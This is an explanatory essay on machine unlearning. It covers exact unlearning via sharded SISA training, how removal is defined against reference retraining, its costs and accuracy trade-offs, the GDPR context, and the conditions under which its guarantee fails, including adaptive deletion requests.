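# Exact unlearning as proof of data removal, and why removal is otherwise hard to verify

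## What does it mean to remove data from a trained model, and who wants proof of it?

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning in which researchers try to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Interest grew from around 2016, when researchers and policymakers saw it as a way to apply the European "right to be forgotten" to trained models (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). People now also ask for unlearning when a developer has trained on copyrighted text without a licence, or on records that an attacker planted to corrupt the model.

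One approach, exact unlearning, is to design the system before training so that each record can affect only certain known parts. When asked to remove a record, the developer retrains those parts without it. The evidence of removal is then how the model was made, so the developer doesn't have to rely on tests of the finished model. How good that evidence is depends on what "removal" means and who is asking for proof.

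### Why deleting the row leaves the model as it was

A neural network is a large collection of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of records, measures the model's error on them, and computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the error fastest. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. After many thousands of steps, the developer keeps the final weights as the trained model. The records are stored in a separate file that the model doesn't need to run, so deleting a record from that file doesn't change the model.

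The developer also can't remove a record by subtracting the change it made to the model during training. Suppose a model guesses a number using a single weight that starts at 0, and each record moves the weight halfway towards the recorded value (this is gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.5). Training on the records 4, 2 and 6, in that order, takes the weight from 0 to 2, leaves it at 2, and then brings it to 4. Training on only 2 and 6 takes it to 1 and then to 3.5, which is the correct result without the first record. Subtracting the first record's step of 2 from the final weight of 4 gives 2 instead, because that record also changed where the later steps started and therefore how large they were.

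In this toy case, each later step halves what remains of the first step's effect, so anyone can calculate the remainder by hand. In a network with billions of weights, how much of an early update survives depends on the weights at every later step, which the update itself has changed. Common training programs also keep running averages of past gradients, and a training example affects those too. Bogen and colleagues conclude that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single training example in a model's weights. A developer can instead train a new model on a dataset that lacks the example.

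### The standard: training again without the data

That new model supplies the definition. Call the full training set D, the removed data F, and everything else the retained data R. Reference retraining means running the same training algorithm on R alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the word "unlearning" in language-model research, set out the usual formal versions:

- Unlearning is **exact** if, for every D and every F, the procedure's output has the same probability distribution as the result of reference retraining.
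- Unlearning is **approximate** if the distance between those two distributions is at most some tolerance τ, under a stated measure of distance.

One popular measure of how close an unlearned model is to a retrained one comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a single record can change a result. For every set S of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model falls in S must be at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model does, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean that the two are hard to tell apart. Many researchers also use "approximate unlearning" for methods that are meant to match the retrained model's behaviour but have no proven bound.

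The definitions use distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random weights or process the records in a different order, so there is usually no single "model without the data" to match. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Ken Liu, 2024) gives an equivalent condition, which is that the unlearned and retrained models can be exactly the same when the randomness is fixed.

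Repeating a training run exactly requires fixing more than the randomness. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, points out that the run also depends on how the program groups records into batches, the schedule of step sizes, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If a batch of eight records loses one, the program can leave the slot empty, or it can pull the next record forward and so shift every later batch. Both count as training without the record, but they produced different weights in all four deletions that Abdullah X tested on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. A claim of bit-for-bit equality therefore has to name the exact run that serves as the reference.

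Retraining from scratch trivially meets the exact standard, but it is often too expensive for large models. Exact methods try to reach the same result with less retraining. Bogen and colleagues say "structural removal" instead of "exact unlearning" because they fear that readers will take "exact" to mean that these methods can perfectly unlearn anything. The worry is fair, since the guarantee covers only the records on the list and does not extend to a fact or style that other records also contain.

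### Removing records and suppressing outputs

Many people who want a model to "forget" something want it to stop producing certain outputs, and have no specific training records in mind. A company may want its chatbot to stop giving out a home address or helping with explosives, wherever the model learned the information. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and argue that achieving either removal or suppression does not achieve the other.

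CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, is an example of removal without suppression. Its training set excludes unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but includes people's own photographs in which he appears, so the model can still generate images that resemble him. Likewise, a developer could delete every record of a phone number and retrain, and the new model might still produce that number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general.

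Yoon and colleagues also imagine the converse case, in which a developer trains a model without permission on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, and must later unlearn them. The developer teaches the model to refuse the questions in that collection. A test on those questions would then show perfect forgetting, even though the model kept the general mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. Under the retraining standard, the model must also lose that skill, to the extent that a model trained without the solutions would lack it. Yoon and colleagues accept this uncomfortable consequence. A method designed to keep a skill that came from the removed data may be useful, but in their view it solves a different problem.

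They would therefore reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of records, judged against retraining, and call the rest by other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment. Much of the existing literature on unlearning would then need a different label. For example, WMDP, a widely used test of "unlearning", measures whether a model gets worse at answering questions about biological, chemical and cyber security hazards, and is not tied to a defined set of training records.

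An obvious objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a leading model just to have something to compare against. Yoon and colleagues reply that even if a goal is too expensive to reach, its name should not be given to an easier one. A developer who cannot retrain can name a substitute, such as the last copy of the model saved before the disputed data was added, and explain what it does and does not approximate. They are more willing to accept a proposal to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that the definition of each qualified term specifies what counts as evidence.

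Researchers agree on the distinction but not on what to call it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, draw a similar line but nearly reverse the labels. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of the listed examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole wider category from which those examples came. Researchers also classify the same method differently. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the removed data to raise the model's error there. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify it as removal-intended, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression. Ren and colleagues sort methods by their designers' intent, and also discuss findings that many of the removal-intended methods may work like suppression in practice.

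So a company's statement that it has "unlearned" someone's data means little until the company names its baseline. Removing listed records is better suited to proof than the other goals because it has a definite criterion, which is that the result must match reference retraining, either exactly or within the stated tolerance. By contrast, whether a model has "forgotten Mickey Mouse" depends on what someone chooses to count as forgetting.

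### The legal motive

Ren and colleagues expect that suppression may not be enough under data protection law. They and most others have in mind Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, reviewed the use of this right in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person needs one of six grounds for erasure, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and an organisation can refuse under five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. The regulators questioned 764 organisations and found that some had trouble erasing data even from ordinary back-up copies.

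It is unsettled whether Article 17 applies to trained models. Liu notes that it worked well for structured data, such as the links Google removed from its search index, and that its drafters did not have machine learning in mind. Machine-learning researchers often assume that it covers the model as well as the training file. Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as common but still very much in dispute, and they think destroying a whole model over one person's request would stretch the article too far. If the article covers only the training file, deleting the person's row is enough, and Article 17 gives nobody a reason to demand proof about the model's weights.

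The latest relevant European text is the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026. It concerns developers who collect web pages in bulk for training. Most of them rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis, so they must show that the rights of the people whose data they collect do not outweigh that interest. According to the law firm Reed Smith, one factor in that balance is that removing personal data from a trained model is nearly impossible. The National Law Review commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) also says the board admits that what a model has learned cannot currently be unlearned easily. Consultation ran to the end of October, and Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year.

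The board thus treats the difficulty of removal as something to weigh before training begins. The safeguards it lists include excluding some sources from collection, deleting or anonymising personal data as early as possible, and limiting what models memorise. A developer who could show real removal would presumably fare better in that assessment, though how much better is guesswork.

### "The algorithm is the proof"

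Showing that data has been removed is the hard part, and this is where exact unlearning has its strongest claim. Liu wrote in May 2024 that formally proving a model has unlearned something is otherwise quite challenging, but that with exact unlearning, "The algorithm is the proof." In SISA, the standard design of this kind, a developer divides the training data among several separately trained parts, and so knows from the design that a record given to one part never contributed to the others. Once the developer has retrained that part without the record, no part of the model is influenced by it.

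The person who built the system knows all this. Other people want proof too, but they have less information.

The **operator** runs the system and carries out the removal. Operators know which record went to which part because their own software put it there, so the design gives them most of the proof. They still need to check that the code worked as intended and that retraining started from a state the record had never touched, but they are checking for bugs rather than deception.

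An **auditor**, perhaps a regulator or a court-appointed expert, has access to the operator's records but was not present at the training. A description of the design shows the auditor only what should have happened. Proof would consist of records complete enough to repeat the work, a repetition that produces the same weights, and some reason to believe that those weights are the ones in public use. Abdullah X's released files, a small example, include digital fingerprints of the data, the training plan and the resulting weights, so that others can check a replay against them. Abdullah X claims only that the procedure gave the intended result, not that the weights themselves reveal which records the operator once used. Liu warns that even exact unlearning may be impossible to audit from the weights alone.

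The **data owner**, often the person who asked for the removal, can usually only type questions into the finished product. The answers are ambiguous evidence. If the model still produces her details, they may come from other pages that the operator was free to use. If it declines to answer, the operator may have added a filter and left the weights unchanged. She needs a model from reference retraining for comparison, and if one exists, the operator has it. Statistical tests such as membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data, can make removal seem more or less likely. Otherwise she depends on the operator's word or on an auditor she trusts.

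How much this matters to a data owner depends on what she wants. Liu observes that if the only requirement is poor performance on a specified set of inputs, such as certain photographs of faces, even a rough adjustment of the finished model can pass an audit. An owner who only wants her address to stop appearing might reasonably settle for such a test. Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing the outputs may be no remedy at all if she objects that she never agreed to the use of her data.

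## Why does a model built from isolated parts prove removal by construction?

Removal is easiest to prove when a model depends on its training data only through a few totals. Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), introduced machine unlearning with models of this kind. The developer fixes a small number of functions g₁, …, gₘ before training, applies each one to every record xᵢ, and adds up the results. The learning program then works from the sums alone:

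model = Learn(G₁, …, Gₘ), where Gₖ = Σᵢ gₖ(xᵢ)

To remove a record, the operator subtracts its contribution from each sum and runs Learn again. The new sums equal the sums over the retained data, so the new model is identical to one retrained from scratch on that data.

Simple spam filters work this way. Suppose the training data has 400 spam messages and 120 of them contain the word "prize". The filter estimates the chance of seeing "prize" in a spam message as 120/400, or 0.300. If the operator removes one of those 120 messages, the estimate becomes 119/399, or about 0.298, without processing the other messages again. Cao and Yang tried the same method on a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Removing a sample by subtraction took less than a second, compared with more than a day for retraining, and they had to change only 21 lines of code.

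Neural networks don't fit this form. Each record's gradient depends on the records that came before it, so nobody can fix the functions in advance. For iterative methods like this, Cao and Yang suggested subtracting the record's contribution from the final state and continuing to train on the retained data until the model converges. If training can converge to only one state, the result is the same as retraining. If it can converge to several, they accept any result that some retraining run could have produced. This is weaker than requiring the distributions to match, because an operator could always pick the possible result closest to the old model.

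In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) required the two distributions to be equal and listed design principles that reduce the computation needed for deletion. One is linearity, which covers Cao and Yang's sums. Another is modularity, where each part of a model depends only on a known subset of the data, so the developer has to recompute only the parts that used the deleted record. Each part can be any kind of model, including a neural network.

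### How SISA works

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, used this idea in SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Three of them later wrote a plain account of it, *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot, 2020), with examples of a million records in ten shards and of a shard with five slices. Put together, the procedure is:

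1. The developer splits the million records into ten shards of 100,000, with each record in only one shard.
2. The developer trains a separate component on each shard. The components exchange no gradients or weights. (In ordinary distributed training, each machine also has its own portion of the data, but the machines pool their updates, so every record affects the whole model.)
3. Training within a shard goes in five stages, one for each slice of 20,000 records. The first stage uses slice 1, the next uses slices 1 and 2 together, and the last uses all five. The program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, after every stage.
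4. To classify a new input, the system runs all ten components and outputs the label with the most votes.

Suppose someone asks the operator to remove a record in slice 4 of shard 7. The operator deletes the record, loads the checkpoint saved for shard 7 after slice 3, and repeats the last two stages of training. The other nine components stay as they are. Even without slices, the operator would have to retrain on only 99,999 records, compared with 999,999 for a single model.

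The voting rule must not learn from the training data, or the operator might have to retrain it too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a controller that learns which components to trust for which inputs, but decided that the modest gain in accuracy didn't justify the extra retraining it might need. Slicing also needs a training method that can continue from a saved state. Gradient descent can do this, but a decision tree can't, because new data may change its first split, which would force the developer to rebuild the whole tree.

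### Why the result matches retraining

Bourtoule and colleagues hold SISA to the exact standard, which requires the two distributions to be identical. They add that the provider needs evidence of the match, and that in their work the evidence "takes the form of a training algorithm".

Let D₁, …, D_S be the shards, and let component j be A(Dⱼ, rⱼ), where A is the training algorithm and rⱼ stands for all the random choices in that component's training, such as the starting weights and the order of the records. This notation follows *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021), which treats training as a fixed calculation once the random choices are made. The random choices for different components are independent.

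Say the record x is in shard k. Reference retraining under the same partition would produce

A(D₁, r₁), …, A(Dₖ without x, rₖ), …, A(D_S, r_S)

with new random choices throughout. Compare this with what the operator has after the removal. For every shard other than k, the data is the same in both cases and the random choices come from the same distribution. The existing component is therefore already a fair sample of what reference retraining would give, and training it again would achieve nothing. For shard k, the operator does exactly what reference retraining would do. Each component on its own thus has the right distribution. Because the random choices are independent, the joint distribution of all S components is the product of the separate ones, so it matches as well. The vote is a fixed rule applied to the components, so the system's predictions also have the same distribution.

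The last part of the argument relies on independence. Suppose all ten components began from the same random starting weights, and the operator retrained component 7 from new ones. Each component would look right on its own, but reference retraining would never produce this combination, because it would start all ten from the same weights. The operator could fix this by reusing the old starting weights. The argument also assumes that the choice of which record to remove doesn't depend on the random choices. This assumption can fail when people decide what to remove after seeing the model.

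The same reasoning justifies starting from a checkpoint. The weights after each stage depend only on the weights before it, the slices in use and some new random choices. If x is in slice 4, it did not affect the checkpoint after slice 3, so that checkpoint is also a fair sample of what training without x would give. *FedShard* (2025), which covers training spread over many clients, gives the general condition that an operator can reuse a saved result if the removed data was not in its training set and had not affected its starting point.

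To prove removal, the isolated part of a model must start out independent of the removed data, and every update to it must use only retained data. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* with a proof that follows the weights one training step at a time. Their network has core weights, which they update using only the retained data, and extra weights, which they train on everything and can switch off. The core weights start out independent of the removed data, and each step that uses only retained records keeps them independent, so they are still independent when training ends. The proof depends on the independent start, because core weights that already depended on the removed data would still depend on it even if all later updates used only retained data.

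S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, distinguish causal exactness, meaning that the removed data was never an input to the calculation, from distributional exactness, meaning that the result is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model. Plain SISA has both properties. In their variant, the operator retrains the affected component partly to imitate the outputs of the unaffected ones, which improves accuracy. For a single removal, the removed record is still not an input, but the new component no longer has the distribution that plain retraining would give, so S K and colleagues claim only causal exactness. That might satisfy a person who objects to any use of her data, but it falls short of the usual definition of exact unlearning.

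This construction proves removal only to someone who knows that the provider followed the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest provider and say that the guarantee holds if the provider implements the algorithm correctly. They suggest that providers could release their code and regulators could audit it.

### A worked example with averages

An example with no randomness shows what "exact" unlearning does and doesn't guarantee. Suppose the training data are the six numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, each component is the mean of its shard, and the system outputs the average of the components.

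| | Shard 1 | Shard 2 | Shard 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 10, 12 | |
| Components | 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Components after removing 8 | 3 | 6 | 11 | about 6.67 |

The operator recomputes only the middle component. The removal is exact because someone who ran the same sharded procedure from scratch on only the other five numbers would also get 3, 6 and 11, and so the same output of about 6.67.

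A developer who used one pooled mean would get a different answer after the removal. The pooled mean of all six numbers is also 7, but without the 8 it is 34/5, or 6.8. This removal is exact too, and the developer could do it in Cao and Yang's way, by keeping the total of 42 and the count of 6, then subtracting 8 from the total and 1 from the count. Each design's result matches retraining with its own algorithm but not with the other's.

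The partition is also part of the algorithm. With the shards (2, 8), (4, 6) and (10, 12), the output again starts at 7, but removing 8 leaves components of 2, 5 and 11 and an output of 6. Anyone claiming exact removal therefore has to specify the design and how it divided the data. The claim doesn't cover how a single model trained on all the retained data would have turned out, and with neural networks that model can be very different from the sharded one.

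### Why the proof needs no test of forgetting

The argument does not depend on how the new model responds to questions about the removed record. It may well answer them correctly, because it can generalise from other records.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect in person re-identification, the task of matching photographs of the same person from different cameras. They removed all the photographs of half the 751 people in the training set of Market-1501, a standard collection, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The model still ranked another photograph of the right person first in 90.3% of searches for the removed people. It had learned from the remaining people how to compare photographs, and that skill carried over. A test that treated success on the removed people as a sign of leftover data would therefore have rejected a model that had never used their photographs.

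The original model had an average precision of 99.9% on the removed people, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model. Average precision measures how high a model ranks all the correct matches. But a tester can't interpret a score of, say, 80% without knowing the retrained model's score. The operator of a model built from isolated parts doesn't need that comparison to know that the record is gone.

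Tests can still catch mistakes in the code. S K and colleagues removed all 5,000 cats from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and reported that their plain SISA model still classified 18.6% of cats correctly. A classifier trained without any examples labeled "cat" shouldn't choose that label, and when Chen and colleagues retrained a network on CIFAR-10 without one category, its accuracy on that category was 0%. An operator who saw a figure like 18.6% after what should have been exact removal should suspect a bug or a problem with the measurement.

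### What removal costs

Liu points out that exact unlearning turns the problem into one of accuracy and efficiency, which are much easier to measure than forgetting. To estimate efficiency, Bourtoule and colleagues derived formulas for the number of records the operator has to retrain on, after checking on three datasets that training time rises in proportion to that number.

Let N be the number of records, S the number of shards and K the number of removal requests, which fall on the shards at random. If the operator deals with requests one at a time, each costs about N/S records. The expected total is

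(N/S + 1/(2S) − 1)K − K²/(2S)

where the smaller terms appear because shards shrink as records leave them. If the operator collects the K requests and handles them together, each affected shard needs retraining only once, and the expected cost is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

Here (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that all K requests miss a given shard.

Slicing saves less than one might expect. With R slices in a shard of D records, and a training budget equal to e′ full passes over the shard, retraining after one removal costs on average

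e′D(2/3 + 1/(3R))

Even with a huge number of slices, retraining after a removal takes on average at least two thirds of the compute needed to retrain the whole shard, so slicing makes removal at most 1.5 times faster on average. The removed record is on average about halfway through the slices, but the stages the operator can skip are the early ones, which use the least data. At best, the record is in the last slice, and slicing alone makes removal (R + 1)/2 times faster, where R is the number of slices per shard. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing one record is about 30 times faster than full retraining on average and 510 times faster at best.

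Those figures drop quickly as requests accumulate. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this set-up on Purchase (shopping records), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). The third column below comes from the batch formula and does not account for slicing.

| Dataset | Requests | Expected share of data to retrain | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
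|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 34% | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 60% | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 86% | 1.36 times | 19.45 points (top-5) |

(Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.)

Most of the difference in SISA's speed-up between tasks comes from the number of unlearning requests, not from task difficulty. Bourtoule and colleagues set requests at about 0.003% of each dataset, so larger datasets got more of them, while the number of shards stayed at 20. With 20 shards, an operator who receives 60 requests in one batch can expect to retrain on about 95% of the data. This is why they say that the benefit lasts only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard.

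They argue that this is enough in practice, because Google's experience with the right to be forgotten suggests removal requests for only about one record in a million. Whether it is enough depends on the size of the dataset. At that rate, a company with a billion records would get 1,000 requests, and if it handled them in one batch, it would need more than 300 shards to save much retraining. The company could use smaller batches, but then it would have to retrain more often.

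An operator who can guess who is likely to request removal can group those people's records so that requests affect fewer shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this on SVHN with three imaginary countries whose residents made requests at different rates. Grouping the records reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also warn that the people most likely to make requests may belong to groups the model already disadvantages, and that grouping their records could make its predictions less fair.

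### What isolation costs in accuracy

Accuracy fell sharply on ImageNet because each component had too few examples of each category. The dataset has about 1.28 million training pictures, so with 20 shards each component gets only about 64 pictures per category. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy but can't replace the missing examples. Purchase has only two categories and SVHN ten, so their components still had plenty of examples of each. Even on the easier datasets, accuracy fell by more than 5 points once there were more than 20 shards.

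More recent results show the same problem. With ten shards on CIFAR-10, S K and colleagues measured 82.3% accuracy for SISA after a removal, compared with about 93% for a single retrained model. On CIFAR-100, where each shard had about 50 images from each of 100 categories, accuracy was only about 21%. Ren and colleagues still treat SISA as the representative exact method, and they see this kind of trade-off as the reason people turn to approximate methods. Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each removal, but training and storage then require more resources.

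A developer could also train on a single shard and discard the rest of the data. Removal would then take even less computation, because most requests would concern records that the model had never used. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this option as a baseline and found that SISA, with its additional components, was consistently more accurate. Accuracy also depends on how the system combines the components' predictions. On ImageNet, averaging their full lists of probabilities instead of counting votes cut the average top-5 loss from 16.14 to 11.77 points.

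The biggest improvement came from starting with a network already trained on other data. Bourtoule and colleagues used SISA with ten shards to adapt an ImageNet-trained network to CIFAR-100. The accuracy lost to sharding fell to about 4 points, and to less than 1 point for top-5 accuracy. The operator can remove any CIFAR-100 picture exactly by retraining one component. This doesn't work for ImageNet pictures, because all ten components started from the same ImageNet weights.

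## What must be true for that proof to hold, and what does it not cover?

Retraining one component of a sharded model matches retraining the whole system only if that component really was isolated. In practice this depends on five conditions:

- The operator has found every copy of the record.
- The record did not affect which shards the other records went to.
- The operator fitted everything the components share, such as a tokenizer or a pretrained base, without the record.
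- No other component learned from the outputs of one that had used the record.
- People did not choose what to remove by looking at the model.

An operator can follow the removal procedure to the letter and still not achieve exact removal if one of these conditions is false.

### Copies of the record

A dataset collected from the web often has the same text in several rows, which can end up in different shards. Suppose a person asks the operator to remove a post that is in shards 3 and 7. If the operator deletes only the row in shard 7, the removal is exact for that row, but component 3 keeps whatever it learned from the other copy.

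If a text has ten copies and a search finds each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all ten is only about 60%. Copies also increase the amount of retraining, because ten copies scattered at random over 20 shards affect about eight of them on average. An operator can avoid this extra retraining by using a fingerprint of each text to choose its shard, so that identical texts always go to the same one.

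Fingerprints don't help find near-copies, because changing one comma changes the fingerprint. Liu warns that, for this reason, keeping protected text out of a training set can be a hard de-duplication problem. *Data Duplication* (2025) describes near-duplicates deliberately made to look different to a person but have almost the same features to a model. An operator who searches by eye, or by matching text or pixels, could easily miss them.

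### How records are assigned to shards

The rule that assigns records to shards is part of the training algorithm, so reference retraining applies it again to the retained data. If the removed record affected how other records were assigned, the operator keeps a partition that reference retraining would not produce.

Suppose an operator wants each component to specialise, and so puts numbers below the overall mean in one shard and the rest in another. The data are 2, 4, 6, 10, 14 and 30, with a mean of 11. As before, each component is the mean of its shard and the system outputs the average of the components. The operator then removes the 30:

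| | Low shard | High shard | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 2, 4, 6, 10 | 14, 30 | 13.75 |
| After deleting 30 and recomputing its shard | 2, 4, 6, 10 | 14 | 9.75 |
| Reference retraining (new mean 7.2) | 2, 4, 6 | 10, 14 | 8 |

The 10 is in the low shard only because the 30 once raised the mean. The 30 is no longer in either component's data, but it still affects the output. A rule that assigns each record to a shard using only a fact about that record, such as the country a person lives in, avoids this problem because removing one person doesn't move anyone else to a different shard.

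Independent random assignment is also safe. Each record goes to one of the S shards with probability 1/S, regardless of where the others go. After a removal, the remaining records are still spread this way, so the existing partition is a fair sample of what a new run would give. Gupta and colleagues prove this for a variant in which each shard includes each record with a fixed probability, so a record can be in several shards or none. They show that each successive removal leaves these probabilities unchanged, as long as the requests don't depend on the model.

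Forcing the shards to be the same size breaks this independence, because a record can't go into a shard that others have filled. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes SISA's shards as approximately equal in size, so the point matters for how people implement it. Take four records, A, B, C and D, in two shards of two. A and B share a shard with probability 1/3. If the operator removes C and D, that probability is still 1/3, but a new run with equal shards would always separate A and B. With independent assignment, the probability would be 1/2 both before and after. (Removing only one record does no harm, since the other three split two and one, as they would in a new run.)

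Liu concedes in a footnote that, for this reason, SISA may not be strictly exact after a series of removals, but considers the difference too subtle to matter in practice. A rough calculation supports this when requests are spread evenly. If an operator splits a million records into ten equal shards and then removes 1,000 at random, each shard loses 100, give or take 10, so the shards then differ in size by roughly 0.01%. The difference could be much larger if the operator had grouped likely requesters together and most requests fell on one shard.

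### Parts that the components share

Bourtoule and colleagues require that no information flows between components, but information can also reach all of them from a common source. Let h(D) be everything the operator fitted on the whole dataset D before training the components, so that component j, in the earlier notation, is A(Dⱼ, h(D), rⱼ). When the operator removes x and retrains one component, the others still use h(D), while reference retraining would use h(D without x). A record can therefore influence components whose shards never contained it.

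Several ordinary parts of a system can carry this influence:

- A **pretrained base** is a network that developers train first and then copy as the starting point for every component. If its training data included the record, so did the history of every component.
- A **tokenizer** splits text into the pieces that a language model processes. Developers usually fit it by looking for strings that occur often. If an unusual surname is frequent in the removed data, it may get a piece of its own, which stays in the vocabulary even after the operator retrains every component.
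- **Hyperparameters** are settings such as the step size, which developers choose by comparing trial runs. A record used in those trials may have tipped the choice.
- A **router** decides which component handles an input, and **aggregation weights** decide how much each component's answer counts. If the operator fitted either on the training data, the record can affect the final answer through them.

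These differ greatly in how much they can reveal. A choice among eight step sizes carries at most three bits about the whole dataset, whereas a pretrained base model may have memorised entire passages. But any difference, however small, violates strict exactness.

The cleanest solution is to fit shared parts only on data that nobody will ask to remove. Gupta and colleagues mention an earlier method that pretrains a network on such data and then adapts it to users' data. The operator can also refit a tokenizer without the record, which takes little compute compared with training. If the vocabulary is unchanged, the other components are as they would have been without the record. If it changes, exact removal requires retraining all of them.

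An operator could instead declare the tokenizer or base model a fixed part of the algorithm. The result would then match reference retraining by definition, but the reference would still be influenced by the removed data. Anyone judging a claim of exactness therefore needs to know what the reference run started from.

### Components that learn from one another

Developers often train one model on another's outputs to pass on skills. Suppose component 7 was trained on a record, and the operator later used its answers as training examples for component 3. Retraining component 7 without the record does not remove whatever component 3 learned from those answers. The same thing happens when an old version of the system labels new data or writes synthetic examples that the operator then adds to a shard.

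Such links build up in IDSISA, the variant in which a retrained component partly imitates the unaffected ones. Suppose the operator retrains component 7 this way after removing a record. That record is gone, but component 7 has now learned from components trained on other shards, including shard 3. If someone later asks to remove a record from shard 3, the operator must also retrain component 7, without letting it imitate the old component 3.

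An operator can deal with this by recording every model and generated dataset that went into each component, then retraining everything that depends on the removed record. But if enough components are linked, that could mean retraining most of the system, which sharding was supposed to avoid.

### Requests from people who have seen the model

People often ask for removal because of what they have learned from the model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tries a new language model and sees no reason to act. A few weeks and several updates later, she learns that it now reproduces her personal information and asks the company to remove her data. Gupta and colleagues imagine security researchers publishing a technique that identifies certain people in the training data, many of whom then ask for their data to be removed.

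Researchers call deletion requests adaptive when people choose them after seeing the published model. These requests are a problem because the model reveals something about the random choices behind it, including which records share a shard. The proof for SISA assumes that the components the operator keeps are fair samples of what new training would produce. This is no longer true once people have chosen their requests by looking at those components, just as a hand of cards is no longer random after the player has discarded the low ones.

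Gupta and colleagues demonstrate the failure with an artificial dataset in which every record appears twice. The operator assigns the rows at random to three shards. Each shard's component is a lookup table that returns the right label for any record in that shard and a blank for anything else, and the system outputs the majority answer. If the two copies of a record are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the pairs, two of the three components return the right label and the system's output is correct. If both copies are in the same shard, the other two components return blanks and the output is wrong.

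Suppose people request removal of every record the system labels correctly. The only pairs left are those that share a shard, so the system is wrong about every remaining record. Full retraining would assign these records to shards again, and the new system would label about two thirds of them correctly. If ten pairs are left, the chance that a new assignment would keep every pair together is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

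The requests in this example depend only on the first published model, so collecting them all and processing them in one batch doesn't help if people could try the model beforehand. Cianfarani and Cohen would call such a batch non-adaptive, because their definition lets requesters see the initial model. The batch is adaptive under the definition that Gupta and colleagues use, which is the one that matters for exactness.

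#### The experiments on SISA

Gupta and colleagues then tested SISA with neural networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They made the component models public and guessed that each record was in the shard whose component was most confident about the record's label. They removed the records guessed to be in the first half of the shards, about half of all the data, and checked whether the components for those shards were now less accurate on average than the others. After full retraining, this would happen in 50% of runs, because nothing distinguishes one half of the shards from the other. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals from 300 runs.

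| Dataset | Shards | Correct guesses of the shard | Guesses correct by chance | Runs in which the targeted half did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 65.5% | 50% | 95–99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 30.3% | 17% | 89–95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 59.7% | 50% | 98–100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 24.8% | 17% | 82–90% |
| MNIST | 2 | 54.0% | 50% | 93–98% |
| MNIST | 6 | 20.1% | 17% | 85–92% |

Guesses only slightly better than chance were enough to make the result clearly different from full retraining. The effect also appeared when the system published only its final labels. In that test, a simple nearest-neighbour method classified 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, and removing 200 correctly labelled images produced a statistically significant difference.

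An exactness guarantee is supposed to hold for every set of requests, and it does not hold in these tests. The tests are severe, since real requesters rarely coordinate and would hardly ever remove half the data.

#### The repair with differential privacy

A randomised procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one entry of its input can raise the probability of any set of outputs to at most e^ε times what it was, plus δ. The entries are usually people's records, but Gupta and colleagues apply the definition to the random choices behind the model, with one entry for each of the k components.

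The system adds some randomness to its vote, so that the published answers reveal little about any one component's random choices. Requests that people make after seeing the answers can't reveal more than the answers themselves. Given the requests, the random choices are therefore distributed almost as they were at the start, and the ordinary proof for SISA applies with a small error. Formally, except with probability γ over the requests, the chance that the updated system falls in any given set of models is at most e^α times the chance under full retraining, plus β, where

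α = O(ε²k + k√(δ/ε)) and β = γ = O(√(e^(−ε²k) + k√(δ/ε)))

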